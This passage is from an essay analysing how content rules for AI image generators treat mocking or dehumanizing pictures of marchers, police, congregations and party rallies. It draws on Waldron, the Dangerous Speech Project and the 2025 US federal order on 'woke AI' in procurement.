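The threats and dehumanization rules give the same answers if the marchers are replaced with police, immigration agents, a rival party's rally or a religious congregation, since neither rule depends on who the target is. The context rule may become stricter or looser. In Britain in August 2024, while crowds were attacking mosques, it would have blocked pictures of mosque worshippers, though it might allow similar pictures of a large church's congregation in a quiet year.

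Under the protected-groups rule, the generator makes all seven pictures for police, agents and the party rally. For the congregation, it refuses the sludge, the rats and the car. It probably also refuses both clubbing pictures if they show hostility to the religion. It still makes the historical massacre. The sheep picture is unclear, because Christians have long described themselves as a flock with a shepherd, and the same request could come from a parish newsletter.

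Defending that change takes a reason beyond preferring congregations to protesters. The difference between a chosen opinion and an inborn trait isn't enough, since people choose and leave religions too. Waldron's main reason is vulnerability. He calls the equal position of minorities in American society "a recent and fragile achievement" that nobody can take for granted. That is a good reason to protect a small mosque but a weaker one to protect a country's dominant church, although lists of traits normally include "religion", which covers both. In a country where police beat marchers and go unpunished, the marchers may be the more vulnerable group.

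His other reason is that the basic equality of races and sexes is, in his view, more or less settled, so the law loses little by restricting vicious attacks on it. Political questions are still disputed, and he says that if governments banned contemptuous views about welfare recipients or democratic socialism, people could fairly object that the state was enforcing policies after silencing their opponents.

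He illustrates the difference with a Canadian case. In 1997 Hugh Owens advertised a bumper sticker in a Saskatchewan newspaper that cited Bible passages against homosexuality. A board of inquiry ordered Owens and the newspaper to pay $1,500 to three gay men who had complained. The province's appeal court reversed the decision in 2006, partly because Canada was then having a national debate about how the law should treat gay couples. Waldron contrasts this with a sticker from Queensland, Australia, which said that the only right gay people have under God's law is to die. That sticker led to a conviction, and he thinks such penalties are proper even during a debate.

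Waldron doesn't apply the comparison to marchers, but it fits them well. The sheep and sludge pictures are crude contributions to a current argument about a president and his opponents. A picture of marchers exterminated as rats is much closer to the Queensland sticker, because it expresses no position on anything the marchers want. So his reasoning supports giving a congregation more protection from mockery than marchers get. It gives no good reason to refuse pictures of worshippers being exterminated but make the same pictures of marchers.

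The legality rule also gives different answers for different targets, and some of the differences are hard to defend. In England, a generator following it might refuse the rat image when it targets a congregation but make it when it targets a party's supporters. In Germany, the generator might refuse the image when it targets police but make it when it targets protesters, because a court could find protesters too varied to count as a group.

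### The power of the target and of the speaker

The question of power arises directly with police and immigration agents. Waldron tells the history of seditious libel, the crime of publishing attacks on the government. When Congress made such attacks a crime in 1798, federal authority looked precarious. Opponents had called George Washington a thief and a traitor, and somebody had stoned Alexander Hamilton in the streets of New York. Over the next two centuries, people learned that the state was strong enough to ignore abuse, and such prosecutions came to seem inappropriate.

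That is a reason to allow rougher mockery of police than of private citizens, whether or not one likes the police. It covers the sheep, the sludge and the slapstick. It doesn't cover a picture that gives a particular officer's address and shift times, because that officer is as easy to hurt at home as anyone else. The Pittsburgh detective in Knox's song needed a security detail despite having a police force behind him. It doesn't cover extermination either, because an institution's ability to withstand a cartoon doesn't protect its members from being killed. The Dangerous Speech Project accepts that an occupation can define a target group, and gives journalists as an example.

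This rule does not loosen the limits on images of a rival party's rally. Even if the party holds the presidency, the people in the stands, like the "No Kings" marchers, hold no office. If a company treated supporters of the ruling party as powerful, its answers would also change whenever the government did.

A generator can detect some of this. A request for police in uniform identifies the targets as officials, so a company can write an exception for mocking officials and apply it without further information. But the generator can't measure how much power a group has in a particular town, and it may misjudge a single person. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that an attack on one individual can be an attack on the group that person represents. Harry Sisson, the influencer shown under the sludge, was arguably targeted both as an individual and as a symbol of the marchers.

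The speaker's power matters at least as much. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* treats hate speech as more serious when it comes from public servants, who must not discriminate among citizens. The speaker's power is a legitimate reason to treat two identical pictures differently, provided that the rule applies to governors of either party. But the generator usually has no information about it. A pseudonymous meme-maker generated the "King Trump" clip, and the president posted it later.

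The one exception is when a government agency is the customer, because the company then knows who the speaker is. Its contract could forbid the agency to make degrading pictures of the citizens it serves. That would not have prevented the sludge clip, but it would apply to an agency that made such pictures itself.

### Political neutrality

A company can be politically neutral by giving the same answer to the same request whichever side the target is on, or by refusing equal numbers of requests from each side. These approaches conflict whenever one side asks for more forbidden pictures. If left-wing users made most of the requests for pictures calling for their opponents' extermination one month, a uniform rule would refuse more left-wing requests that month, and evening out the numbers would mean applying a laxer standard to left-wing users. Only treating the same request the same way makes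 sense as a rule for requests. The counts are still worth checking, because a lopsided total may mean that a filter recognises one side's symbols better than the other's.

A rule based on a list of protected traits treats the left and the right alike, but it prohibits mockery of a religion and allows similar mockery of a political movement. That looks partisan to people whose politics and religion are closely linked.

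The US government applies its own idea of neutrality when it buys AI models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. According to the law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order stops agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Agencies may buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

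The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, turned the order into instructions that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add both principles to their contract requirements and give staff a way to report outputs that break them. In May 2026 an acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) described the principles as ones agencies must enforce when they buy language models. OMB's memo lapses in December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

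The order covers government purchases, so it doesn't tell a company what to draw for the public. It mainly concerns text, but Briefly's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* quotes a report that agencies should also use the guidance for image and voice tools. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* explains that a neutral tool avoids deliberately built-in political judgements unless a user explicitly prompts for them. So a tool could draw sludge on protesters at an official's request without being biased, but drawing it on one party's rally and refusing to draw it on the other's would be a clear violation.

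It is less clear whether a refusal to degrade anybody counts as a political judgement. A supplier could fairly easily defend a dehumanization rule as neutral, because it names an act and covers everyone. A list of traits that includes race and sex but not party would be harder to defend to an official who regards such lists as part of a diversity agenda. That official would have the kind of discretion Strossen distrusts. In a talk reported in Claremont McKenna College's *Leading censorship opponent says First Amendment advocates must also speak against hate*, she rejected giving officials power that is "irreducibly subjective and discretionary". She was talking about hate speech laws, but judging whether a model has a social agenda is at least as subjective.

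A supplier that sells the same model to agencies and to the public may find it cheaper to write one set of rules for both. The order could then affect what ordinary users can make, even without a law that applies to them.

### What a generator can apply alone

The dehumanization rule suits a generator best, because nearly all the information required to apply it is in the request and the finished picture. The software must still recognise allegory, though, and today's detectors do this badly when animals replace people. Applying the protected-groups rule also requires recognising allegory, as well as judging whether the image is hostile, as the sheep in the parish newsletter show.

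A generator can partly apply the threats rule by looking for names, addresses, dates and places in the request and refusing violence against real people when it finds them. It will miss a threat that the user makes by adding a caption later, and it will sometimes block an organiser's poster. A company could reduce those mistakes by having the generator ask what the date is for, though someone making a threat can lie.

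The context rule mostly depends on information that a platform has. The Dangerous Speech Project says its analysis requires extensive knowledge of the language, culture and social conditions, or advisers who have it. A filter that receives only a sentence of text has no information about the audience and little about the speaker. But a generator's operator knows the date and often the user's country. During a wave of attacks on mosques or marches, a company could temporarily lower the probability threshold for blocking violent pictures of that group. It would need to decide in advance what counts as a wave of attacks, and use the same definition whichever group was under attack.

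The legality rule is the hardest to apply faithfully, though it looks simple. Whether a picture is a crime depends on the country, whether anyone publishes it, and what that person knew or intended, none of which a generator can detect when it makes the picture. The operator would have to guess which pictures would be illegal if posted, and a cautious company would refuse more than the law prohibits. The generator can embed a mark in the file, but viewers will see it only if the platform displays it.

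Meta runs both an image generator and social networks, so it could check a picture when a user requests it and again when someone posts it with a caption and a date. OpenAI and Google more often have to rely on platforms they do not control, including Truth Social, where Trump posted the sludge clip.
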